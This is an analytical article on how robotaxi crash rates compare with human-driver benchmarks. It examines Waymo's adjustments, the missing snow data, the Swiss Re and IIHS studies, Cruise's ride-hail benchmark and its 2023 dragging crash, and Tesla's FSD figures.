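A later Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted the human baseline for time as well as place. It combined traffic volumes by hour and day from the data company Inrix with county crash records. The study estimated that people driving in the same places, on the same days and at the same hours as the robotaxis would have had crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall average, depending on the type of crash. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's rate was below this adjusted benchmark by 82% for injury crashes, 86% for airbag crashes and 90% for serious or fatal injuries.

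These reductions are close to the ones on Waymo's safety page, which adjusts for place but not for time. With a gap this wide, changing the benchmark has little effect on the percentage. For example, raising the human rate by another 10% would change an 82% reduction to about 84%.

### The missing number for weather

To reweight for weather, an analyst would replace the map cells with, say, dry roads, rain and snow. For each kind of weather, the formula needs robotaxi miles, human crashes and human miles. An operator can work out robotaxi miles from its cars' logs, and police reports usually record the weather at a crash.

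Public figures for human mileage are annual averages, and Chen and colleagues say there is no human mileage data for severe weather.

Crash counts can't replace the missing data on miles driven in each type of weather. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) describes 1,477 crashes involving automated driving, most of them in clear weather on dry roads. This may only mean that the cars did most of their driving in clear weather.

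People drive less in bad weather, so analysts would underestimate the risk of driving in snow if they assumed that the share of miles driven in snow equals the share of hours with snow. Suppose a city has snow in 10% of its hours and 20% of its crashes happen then. If people drove 10% of their miles in those hours, the crash rate per mile would be 2.25 times as high in snow as at other times. If they drove only 8%, it would be nearly 2.9 times as high. City governments sometimes encourage people to stay home. ABC News (2026), in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, reported that Waymo stopped its Bay Area service on November 23 ahead of a storm, after officials had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel.

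Inrix supplied the missing miles by hour, but Kockelman (2024) gives some reason to doubt that it could also supply them by weather. Her study compared travel estimates from Inrix data with counts from permanent traffic counters on Texas highways. Both sources clearly showed differences between days of the week, but the Inrix data didn't show how driving changed from month to month, because the share of vehicles that Inrix tracked shifted unpredictably. A drop in recorded January miles might therefore mean that Inrix had tracked fewer cars, rather than that people had driven less. Comparing a snowy Tuesday with a dry one a week earlier would probably avoid much of this problem.

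Another approach, induced exposure, uses the number of crashes of one type as a stand-in for miles driven. Researchers pick a type that shouldn't depend on what they are studying. One study of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, for example, counted how often other vehicles hit the cars from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a related method to estimate how prone driverless cars are to hitting the vehicle in front.

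Doing this for snow would require a type of crash that snow doesn't affect. There may not be one, because a slippery road makes it harder for every driver to stop.

Outside researchers also lack robotaxi mileage by weather. Waymo publishes its miles for each map cell, but not when the cars drove them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that knowing exactly when and where a fleet drove would be enough to account for many risk factors. Weather could be one of them, because a researcher could look up the conditions for each place and hour. Companies have privacy reasons not to release individual trips, but they could publish totals by type of weather.

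### No snow on either side

The missing weather data creates two separate problems. The first is that some weather, most obviously snow, is absent from both the robotaxi and the human crash data. Waymo acknowledges on its safety page that its current cities "do not have appreciable snow fall."

That is still true of the five areas in Waymo's published comparison, but no longer of its whole service. Waymo opened driverless rides in Denver in September 2026, Prentzel reported in *The Colorado Sun*. The comparison stops at the end of June. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, while Nashville, previously the coldest city in the service, gets less than five.

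The comparison for the five areas is still fair, because neither group benefits from avoiding a hazard that the other faces. Snow would have a weight of zero in the formula because the robotaxis drove no miles in it.

But the result doesn't measure performance in snow. Some of the robotaxis' advantage would presumably carry over, since the software still can't get drunk or look at a phone. However, snow can cover lane markings, block sensors and make a car take much longer to stop. Data from dry streets can't show how large those effects are, so there is no basis for applying the 82% figure to a snowstorm in Denver.

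### When the robotaxis stop for storms

The other problem is that people drive in some bad weather when robotaxis don't. In 2024, Chen and colleagues wrote that Waymo's cars drove in rain and fog but not in heavy fog, heavy rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds. Human drivers could keep going, and their crashes in those hours stay in the benchmark. Weather pauses, when an operator stops or limits service because of the weather, therefore make the operator look better in the comparison.

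Suppose, for illustration, that people crash 4 times per million miles in dry weather and 10 times per million in storms, and drive 2% of their miles in storms. Their overall rate is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 10 = 4.12 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that crashes as often as people do in dry weather and stays parked in storms has a rate of 4, so it looks about 3% safer than people even though it is no safer in the conditions it drives in.

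Snow could make the difference larger because it can stay on the road for days. Snow miles are miles driven while snow is falling or while snow, slush or ice is on the road. If they made up 10% of human driving and had twice the dry-road crash rate of 4, the overall human rate would be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8, or 4.4. A robotaxi that matched human drivers on dry roads and never drove in snow would then look 9% safer.

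In general, if p is the share of human miles in bad weather and r is how many times riskier those miles are, the apparent reduction is:

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + p × (r − 1))

Weather pauses alone can't explain Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. If 2% of human miles were driven in storms, people would have to crash about 230 times as often in storms as in the dry to produce a reduction that large. Even with 10% of miles in snow, they would have to crash more than 45 times as often. If the human crash rate in Waymo's cities were too high by 3%, correcting it would lower the reduction from 82.1% to 81.6%. If it were too high by 10%, the reduction would still be about 80%.

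The bias matters more for a fleet whose advantage is small, or in a city with long winters. A Waymo spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that for the immediate future the company would treat snowfall as any cautious driver would, and pause. Pausing may well be the right decision, since a parked car is unlikely to injure anyone. But an operator that pauses in every snowfall can run in Denver for years without learning how its cars compare with human drivers in snow, and the pauses would still make its crash rate there look slightly better.

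### How a yearly average can hide bad results in snow

If the robotaxis do drive in snow, a good yearly average could hide a poor winter record. With the same human crash rates, 4 per million miles in the dry and 8 in snow, and 10% of miles in snow, the human yearly average is 4.4. If a robotaxi drives the same share of its miles in snow and has a rate of 0.8 in the dry, 80% below the human rate, its dry miles contribute 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, to its yearly average. Its average would reach 4.4 only if its rate in snow were 36.8, which is 4.6 times the human rate in snow.

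| Robotaxi's rate in snow | Compared with people in snow | Robotaxi's yearly average | Compared with people over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 80% lower | 0.88 | 80% lower |
| 8 | the same | 1.52 | 65% lower |
| 16 | twice as high | 2.32 | 47% lower |
| 36.8 | 4.6 times as high | 4.4 | the same |

The third row is probably the most worrying for a regulator. A service with twice the human crash rate in snow could truthfully advertise 47% fewer crashes over the year. It would still prevent crashes overall, but it would prevent more if the cars stopped when it snowed.

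Pooling cities hides even more. Suppose Waymo added 5 million miles from a city like this one to its June 2026 total, with half a million of them in snow at the rate of 36.8 injury crashes per million miles. The new city would add about 22 injury crashes, 18 of them in snow, the same total human drivers would have had over those miles. Waymo's overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80.5%, so readers of the headline figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

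The danger of driving late at night is similarly hard to see in the yearly crash rate for human drivers. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that people drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rates are roughly two to six times the average. At four times the average rate, those hours would account for only about 6% of crashes. Waymo used Inrix data to compare its fleet with human drivers in each time window, and the fleet had a lower rate of injury and airbag crashes in every one. A claim about snow needs the same kind of evidence, so operators should report their snow miles and snow crashes separately.

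Even a separate crash rate for snow would be hard to interpret, because an operator might drive in flurries and stop in blizzards. Suppose people drive 80% of their snow miles in light snow, at 6 crashes per million miles, and 20% in heavy snow, at 16. Their average in snow is 8. A robotaxi that matched them in light snow and parked in heavy snow would have a rate of 6 and look 25% safer. That distortion is much larger than the 3% and 9% in the yearly figures. An operator would therefore need to report how heavy the snow was when its cars were driving and when it took them off the road.

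## Two checks by insurers: Swiss Re's claims data and the IIHS crash study

Waymo's comparison depends on its own choices, such as how to correct police records for missing crashes and how to weight each part of a city. Two insurance-industry studies used different methods. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurance companies), worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims instead of crash reports. IIHS, a research group that car insurers fund, used crash reports but selected the comparable crashes and built the human benchmark itself.

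### What a liability claim counts

When a driver damages someone else's car or injures someone, that person may seek payment from the driver's insurer. Insurers call this a third-party liability claim and record property damage and bodily injury separately.

Crash reports count every vehicle in a crash, whoever caused it, while liability claims mostly count the vehicle whose driver was responsible. If a pickup runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and the pickup's driver gets a sore neck, that counts as an injury crash in Waymo's published rate. But the robotaxi's insurer would normally receive no valid claim, because the pickup's driver was at fault.

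Claims also don't depend on a police report, so two drivers who only swap details may still produce a claim. But some drivers settle small damage in cash to protect their premiums, so claims miss some crashes by human drivers too.

### Swiss Re's results

The main study covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives the counts.

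| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected for all human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against cars of model years 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The counts are small, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Under the exact Poisson method, the 9 property damage claims are consistent with a true average of up to about 17, and the 2 bodily injury claims with up to about 7. Even at those upper limits, Waymo would have 78% fewer property damage claims and 72% fewer bodily injury claims.

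The human figures come from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the team had calibrated the human baseline by zip code in an earlier study, which the larger study extended. Calibrating by zip code serves the same purpose as Waymo's location reweighting, though it may be a looser match. Insurers usually file a policy under the zip code where the car is kept, and a commuter from a quiet suburb may crash downtown. If Swiss Re's records work that way, the rate for a downtown zip code describes the people who live there better than the traffic on its streets.

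The comparison with newer cars addresses a fair objection to the all-driver average, which includes many old cars without modern safety equipment. Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 often have automatic emergency braking, lane keeping assistance and blind spot warnings. The published percentages imply that drivers of those cars would have had about 64 property damage claims and 20 bodily injury claims over Waymo's miles. That is roughly a fifth fewer than average drivers would have had, which closes only a small part of the gap with Waymo. Some of that reduction may come from the kind of people who buy new cars. The study's "latest generation" cars are now five to eight years old, so this benchmark needs updating.

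The earlier study covered only 3.8 million driverless miles. It found 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had, and no bodily injury claims. It also included trained drivers collecting data at the wheel of Waymo's own cars, a group that is hard to find elsewhere. Over 14.4 million miles, they had 34% fewer property damage claims than the human baseline (2.22 per million miles against 3.34) and 45% fewer bodily injury claims, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. This is some evidence that professionals on a paid shift drive better than average, as critics who want a taxi-driver benchmark argue. The driverless cars did better still, but at the baseline rate, a 76% reduction over 3.8 million miles leaves only about three claims.

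### Who did the study, and what claims miss

Waymo supplied the miles for the study and helped to write it. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) has six authors, at least three of whom worked at Waymo: John Scanlon, Trent Victor and Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance. The first study came out in the journal *Heliyon* in 2024. The larger one went to a journal in December 2024, and Waymo still lists it as under peer review. Swiss Re's claims data is private, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison, but anyone can download the files behind Waymo's safety page.

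A claim is also an imperfect sign of fault. Gode told NBC Bay Area that insurers pay claims for many reasons besides responsibility. A company might settle a weak claim to avoid publicity. An injured person might also be more inclined to pursue a large technology company than a neighbor, which would make Waymo's count too high.

The count of two bodily injury claims could be too low, because people can file a claim long after a crash. Both claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. If three more had been filed later, the reduction would have been 81% instead of 92%. The human baseline may allow for late claims, but the expected counts alone don't show whether it does.

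Liability claims leave out some harm. If a car slides off an icy road into a ditch and only its own driver is hurt, there may be no third party to file a claim. That is a serious gap when comparing crash rates in winter.

A count of claims doesn't measure their cost. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), an underwriter warns that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts. One "nuclear verdict", an exceptionally large jury award, could outweigh years of avoided fender-benders. According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before insurers price automated miles differently from human-driven miles.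 That is a reasonable position for setting premiums, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the finding that Waymo's cars cause fewer crashes.

### How IIHS counted the crashes

The IIHS study is more independent. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the company reports that NHTSA collected from July 2021 to December 2024. They aimed to make the companies' list of crashes comparable to a list of police reports, mostly by reading the reports the companies had filed.

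The federal files held 1,692 records, but many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to report each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The authors then dropped 239 that were off public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving. They also dropped two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

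The three authors applied the reasonable-person test by reading the company's written account of each crash. They ignored damage to the cars' exposed and expensive sensors. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't. At least two authors had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They labeled 80 crashes "yes" and 79 "maybe," and both groups are included in the 22% they considered reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these 159 crashes, in about 50 million miles.

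For human drivers, the authors used police-reported crashes from California, Arizona and Texas and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, excluding freeways. They did not adjust for underreporting, because discarding the robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't have reported serves the same purpose.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
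| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's overall rate of crashes per million miles was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Its rate of crashes with an injury was 81% lower than the human rate, very close to Waymo's own figure.

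The Austin result is very weak evidence. Waymo had 2 crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate over the same miles. With so few miles, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

### How much depends on the authors' judgment

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, and Teoh and colleagues call this perhaps the study's main limitation. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases. Without them, Waymo's rate would be 0.50 per million miles, or 88% below the human rate.

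The authors could also have discarded too many crashes. To check, they counted how often the federal data mentioned police involvement, which was in 68% of the crashes they had labeled "yes," 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. They take this as a sign that their method is conservative, because many of the crashes they included had no recorded police involvement. But there were far more "no" crashes than any other kind. Sixteen percent of 577 is about 92, so the authors left out about 92 crashes with police involvement and included about 71 without it. Police may attend a crash without filing a report, especially when a robotaxi is blocking the street, so the 92 aren't all mistakes. Still, the check doesn't show that the count is too high.

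Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to apply a written rule for police reportability to the same kind of company accounts. On a sample restricted to match the IIHS one, the rule classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in proportion, it would be about 79 instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would be 61% below the human rate instead of 68%.

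With about 203 reportable crashes, Waymo would have matched human drivers. For the total to be that high, the authors would have to be wrong about 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they rejected. That is hard to believe, even given the thin descriptions they worked from.

A smaller problem with the pooled human rate is that it weights each area by how much people drive there, which gives Los Angeles far more weight than Waymo's miles would. Weighting the areas by Waymo's miles lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84, and weighting by year as well raises it to 4.12. The overall reduction stays between 67% and 69% in all three cases.

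### Who hits whom

Waymo's totals don't separate crashes in which its cars hit the vehicle ahead from crashes in which they are hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues made that distinction for two-vehicle crashes. In 50 million miles, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, and were hit from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below. The interval for the second figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it doesn't quite prove that people rear-end Waymo's cars less often than they rear-end each other. But it makes it unlikely that the cars' cautious braking leads to many more rear-end crashes than normal.

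The IIHS study also judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or about 0.2 per million miles. The Swiss Re study found 0.36 property damage claims per million miles. The two rates are roughly similar, and it makes sense that the claims rate is higher, because a driver may claim for a dent that neither party would report to the police.

Jang's study of crash types, which requires no mileage data, compares 828 automated-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers is 1 because the data include both vehicles in each crash. Excluding the company with the most crashes changes the driverless ratio to 0.14 and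 widens the interval to 0 to 0.45.

That method assumes that people run into driverless cars about as often as they run into other cars. If driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang tested this by checking how often the cars were stationary at impact. Driverless cars were stopped far more often than human-driven cars in side-on and turning crashes, but not in rear-end crashes, so there is no sign of the problem in the type of crash where it would matter most.

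Two crash types made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition Jang tried. The share of turns across another vehicle's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the language model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, and correcting for that makes the difference larger.

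Jang and the IIHS study both rely on crash descriptions written by the operators, which is a weakness. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the automated car as the striking vehicle, Jang's model labeled only 7 that way from the operator's description. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end ratio. The IIHS study identified the striking vehicle from the descriptions, so its figure of two crashes could be too low. The two studies agree closely, which is reassuring.

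### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

The IIHS study and Waymo's safety page differ most on San Francisco. Human drivers there had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71, more than five times as many, on Waymo's page.

The easiest part of the difference to remove is the underreporting adjustment. Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68 and IIHS doesn't. Doing the same to the IIHS rates gives:

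| Area | IIHS human injury rate | After the same adjustment | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles now match Waymo's almost exactly. Some of this is probably luck, since Waymo's benchmarks cover different years and also include location reweighting, which added 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles in 2024. The San Francisco figure is still 3.6 times higher on Waymo's page.

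Location reweighting explains a little more. In 2024 it raised San Francisco's injury benchmark by 38%. If the increase was the same in June 2026, removing both adjustments would lower Waymo's benchmark from 6.71 to about 3.3, which is 2.6 times the IIHS rate. The size of this effect is uncertain because the benchmark changes with where the cars drive. It was 7.47 in Waymo's release for December 2025 and fell 10% over the next six months, while Bay Area mileage grew by more than half. The benchmark may have fallen because the cars spread into places where people crash less.

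Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the area covered. Waymo's human data comes from the counties where it operates. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, although Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city. A regional average that includes the suburbs is probably too low a benchmark for a car that drives downtown.

Road types may matter too. Where California's files didn't give the road type, the IIHS study sorted freeways from streets partly by name, treating some names beginning with "SR-" (state route) as freeways. Nineteenth Avenue in San Francisco is part of a state route but is an ordinary street with traffic lights. If the study removed any crashes on streets like that while the federal estimates included the miles driven there, the human crash rate would come out too low. The published figures don't show whether this happened,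 or how much the years and vehicle types contributed.

The IIHS study and Waymo's page also count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.31 per million miles in the IIHS study, based on five crashes, and 0.67 on Waymo's page, which includes any alleged injury. The reductions are about 75% in the IIHS study and 90% on Waymo's page, so they differ much less than the benchmarks do.

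The figures least favorable to Waymo are the higher count of its crashes and the lower human benchmark with the underreporting adjustment. Together they give a 64% reduction for San Francisco. If that benchmark replaced Waymo's for San Francisco and nothing else changed, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 71%. The gap remains wide even though this test is harsh on Waymo, because the IIHS benchmark covers a much larger area where driving is probably easier.

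The smaller reduction for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, 35%, has a different explanation. Fewer minor human crashes probably end up in police files in the Bay Area. There, 53% of the human crashes in the files involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, and Bay Area drivers are unlikely to be that much worse at avoiding injury when they crash. Arizona's damage threshold for a report is lower than California's, and local practice may differ further. IIHS researchers judged Waymo's crashes by one standard everywhere, so Waymo looks worst where the police record the fewest minor human crashes.

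The federal mileage estimate for San Francisco is also suspicious. It jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If people had driven as far in 2024 as in 2023, Waymo's 2024 crash rate would have been 46% below the human rate instead of 31%. Teoh and colleagues found that the odd mileage figures made little difference to their conclusions. This is true for the four areas combined because Phoenix's estimate moved in the opposite direction.

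### Empty cars

The IIHS study also helps show how much empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate. In 31 of its 64 driverless Waymo crashes, the Waymo was empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 (81%) damaged only property, compared with 18 (55%) of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo was occupied.

This gives a rough estimate of the empty-car effect. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 39% more injury crashes, and its injury-crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. The effect is much smaller than an estimate based only on counting empty seats.

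Jang measured the same effect in a different way. Among crashes above the severity threshold, 65.6% of those with human drivers involved an injury, compared with 28.1% of driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. The share was 43.8% for driverless cars carrying passengers, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

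That 42% applies to how bad a crash is once it has happened. It would be wrong to take 42% off Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, because most of that reduction comes from having fewer crashes. Cars with passengers may also drive on different routes and at different times from cars returning to a depot, so occupancy may not be the only difference between the two groups.

Towing complicates the rest of the gap. The federal files from 2021 to 2026 have 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated car is usually the one hit. Companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after light damage. Treating any tow as a sign of severity therefore adds minor driverless crashes to the comparison, which lowers the share of driverless crashes that involve injuries.

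Teoh and colleagues describe the empty-car effect as a statistical bias but add that exposing fewer people to injury can count as a public benefit. If an empty robotaxi replaces a driver who was only going back to pick up a fare, one fewer person is at risk.

### Wet roads and the missing snow

The IIHS study includes something that Waymo's page lacks, a breakdown of crashes by road surface:

| Road surface | Waymo's crashes | Human crashes |
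|---|---|---|
| Dry | 62 (96.9%) | 851,038 (94.4%) |
| Wet | 2 (3.1%) | 44,602 (4.9%) |
| Other or unknown | 0 | 5,885 (0.7%) |

Waymo's lower wet-road share, 3.1% against 4.9% for human drivers, is weak evidence that it copes well with rain. If Waymo's true share were the same as the human one, we would expect about three of its 64 crashes to be on wet roads, and chance alone would produce two or fewer nearly 40% of the time.

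Even a larger count wouldn't give a crash rate, because the wet-road miles are unknown. If Waymo drove 5% of its 50 million miles on wet roads, two crashes would be 0.8 per million miles, lower than its dry-road rate of about 1.3. If it drove only 1% on wet roads, perhaps because it paused service in heavy rain, the same two crashes would be 4 per million miles, about three times its dry-road rate. The table also shows that 48% of Waymo's crashes and 8% of human ones were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, but the miles driven on those roads are unknown too, and the difference mostly reflects where each group drives.

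The table has no row for snow or ice. All 64 Waymo crashes were recorded on dry or wet roads, but the four areas get almost no snow, so a crash on snow was very unlikely. Any human crashes on snow are presumably among the 5,885 with another or unknown surface. Swiss Re's claims come from the same four areas, so an insurer pricing coverage for robotaxis in a Denver winter would find no snow losses in either study.

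## Cruise and Tesla: comparisons that are harder to check

Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so IIHS could test the company's safety claim against a human baseline of its own. Similar claims by Cruise and Tesla are harder to test. Cruise compared itself with a human crash rate that it had helped to produce, and Tesla's best-known figures describe cars with a person supervising at the wheel.

### Cruise and the ride-hail benchmark

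Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, passed a million driverless miles in February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Its cars' sensors registered contacts as light as the tap of a hand, but police records don't include such minor contacts for human drivers.

GM and Cruise worked with Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI). According to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), they wanted to estimate the crash rate of ride-hail drivers on the San Francisco streets that Cruise planned to serve first.

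Flannagan's team used a naturalistic driving study, in which instruments record people's ordinary driving. Typically, software flags events such as hard braking or swerving, and a reviewer then checks the video for a crash. The team combined data from two fleets of ride-hail cars that worked from 2016 to 2018. UMTRI's fleet had 1,149 cars and drove about 5.4 million miles. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's fleet had 89 cars with more precise instruments and drove about 0.4 million miles.

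The UMTRI fleet recorded 36.2 crashes per million miles and the Virginia Tech fleet recorded 50.5. The published benchmark is higher than both, at 64.9, or one crash every 15,414 miles. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* explains that some cars carried both sets of instruments, and that Cruise built a statistical model to correct for crashes that either set missed.

As a simplified example of this kind of correction, suppose two systems each find 10 crashes in the same cars, and 5 of the crashes are matched between them. Each system then seems to catch about half of all crashes, so the true total is about 20. But if 8 of the crashes were really the same, and 3 pairs went unmatched because their records differed slightly, the estimate should have been 12.5.

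Two Berkeley researchers, Chen and Shladover (2024), raised a similar objection in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. They argue that the study may have counted some crashes twice because the two datasets didn't match exactly. They also object that the team had a high-confidence crash rate for a small part of San Francisco but used a different, higher one for the whole city. Both problems would make human drivers look worse.

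*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of Waymo's 7.1-million-mile study, gives another reason for caution. It uses San Francisco police records, adjusted for unreported crashes, to estimate a human rate of 10.49 crashes per million miles, less than a sixth of the ride-hail figure. Part of the gap reflects real crashes, since instruments record scrapes that nobody remembers or reports, but how much is unknown.

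### What Cruise claimed

Cruise (2023) first claimed that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over the million miles, 92% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. When the UMTRI study came out that September, Cruise raised the figures to 65%, 94% and 74%, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*.

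Cruise had listed 36 collisions in that million miles, but a 65% reduction from 64.9 would leave only about 23. The company had reasonably tried to count only contacts that the instruments in the human-driven cars would also have detected, which presumably explains the difference. With all 36 collisions, the reduction would have been 45%.

The other two claims rest on even fewer events. The human rate for crashes with a meaningful risk of injury was 11.76 per million miles, so 74% fewer means about three collisions. For the main-contributor claim, Cruise assumed that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of the crashes they are in, without measuring fault across the human fleets. That gives a human rate of 32.45 per million miles, so 94% fewer means about two collisions.

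### Cruise and Waymo beside Uber

Chen and Shladover used a different human baseline, the crashes and miles that Uber reported to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing. All the driving was in San Francisco.

| Fleet | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver, several companies | 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
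| Waymo, driverless | Sept. 2022–Aug. 2023 | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | March 2022–Aug. 2023 | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | June 2022–Aug. 2023 | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |

Together, the two Cruise rows come to 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million. That is 3.9 times Uber's rate but 7% below the ride-hail benchmark, so whether Cruise looks much worse or slightly better than human drivers depends on the baseline.

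Chance doesn't explain the gap with Uber, because at Uber's rate Cruise would have had about 11 crashes. Differences in reporting could explain some of it. Cruise had to report every contact that caused damage, while Uber drivers may not report small ones, so Uber's true rate is probably higher than 15.5. But Waymo reported under the same federal rule as Cruise, and its rate was less than a quarter of Cruise's. I think that comparison is the most informative one in the table, although the two fleets may have driven on different streets and at different hours.

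Cruise's calculated rate may still be too high because it counts only miles driven under passenger-service permits. Those miles total less than the million that Cruise had passed by February 2023. If some of the 44 crashes happened on other driverless miles, the true rate is lower. Cruise's own count of 36 collisions in a million miles still gives a rate 2.3 times Uber's.

Chen and Shladover say the samples are too small to conclude firmly whether the systems are safer than people. This is clearly true for Waymo, whose 14 crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles.

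### The crash that ended the service

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

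A crash rate counts this as one collision, as it would have if the car had stayed where it first stopped. The software's worst mistake came after the impact, in a situation so unusual that a million miles might not include it once. Comparing the average over those miles with any human baseline could not have revealed that the car would drive off with a person underneath it.

The crash also showed that the federal data can be incomplete because it relies on companies' own accounts. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the omission.

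### What Tesla counts as a crash

Tesla's figures mostly concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that it sells to car owners. Because the system is Level 2, FSD's results reflect the software and the driver together.

Tesla counts a crash as a "major collision" when an airbag or another single-use restraint goes off, and it attributes the crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla says it uses five seconds because drivers need time to notice a hazard and take over. NHTSA uses a 30-second window, and Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that a longer window would probably include more crashes in which the software played a part.

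In early 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, against a US average of one per 660,000, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By July, the FSD rate was one per 5.5 million miles. Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic braking on had one major collision per 2.2 million miles, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026).

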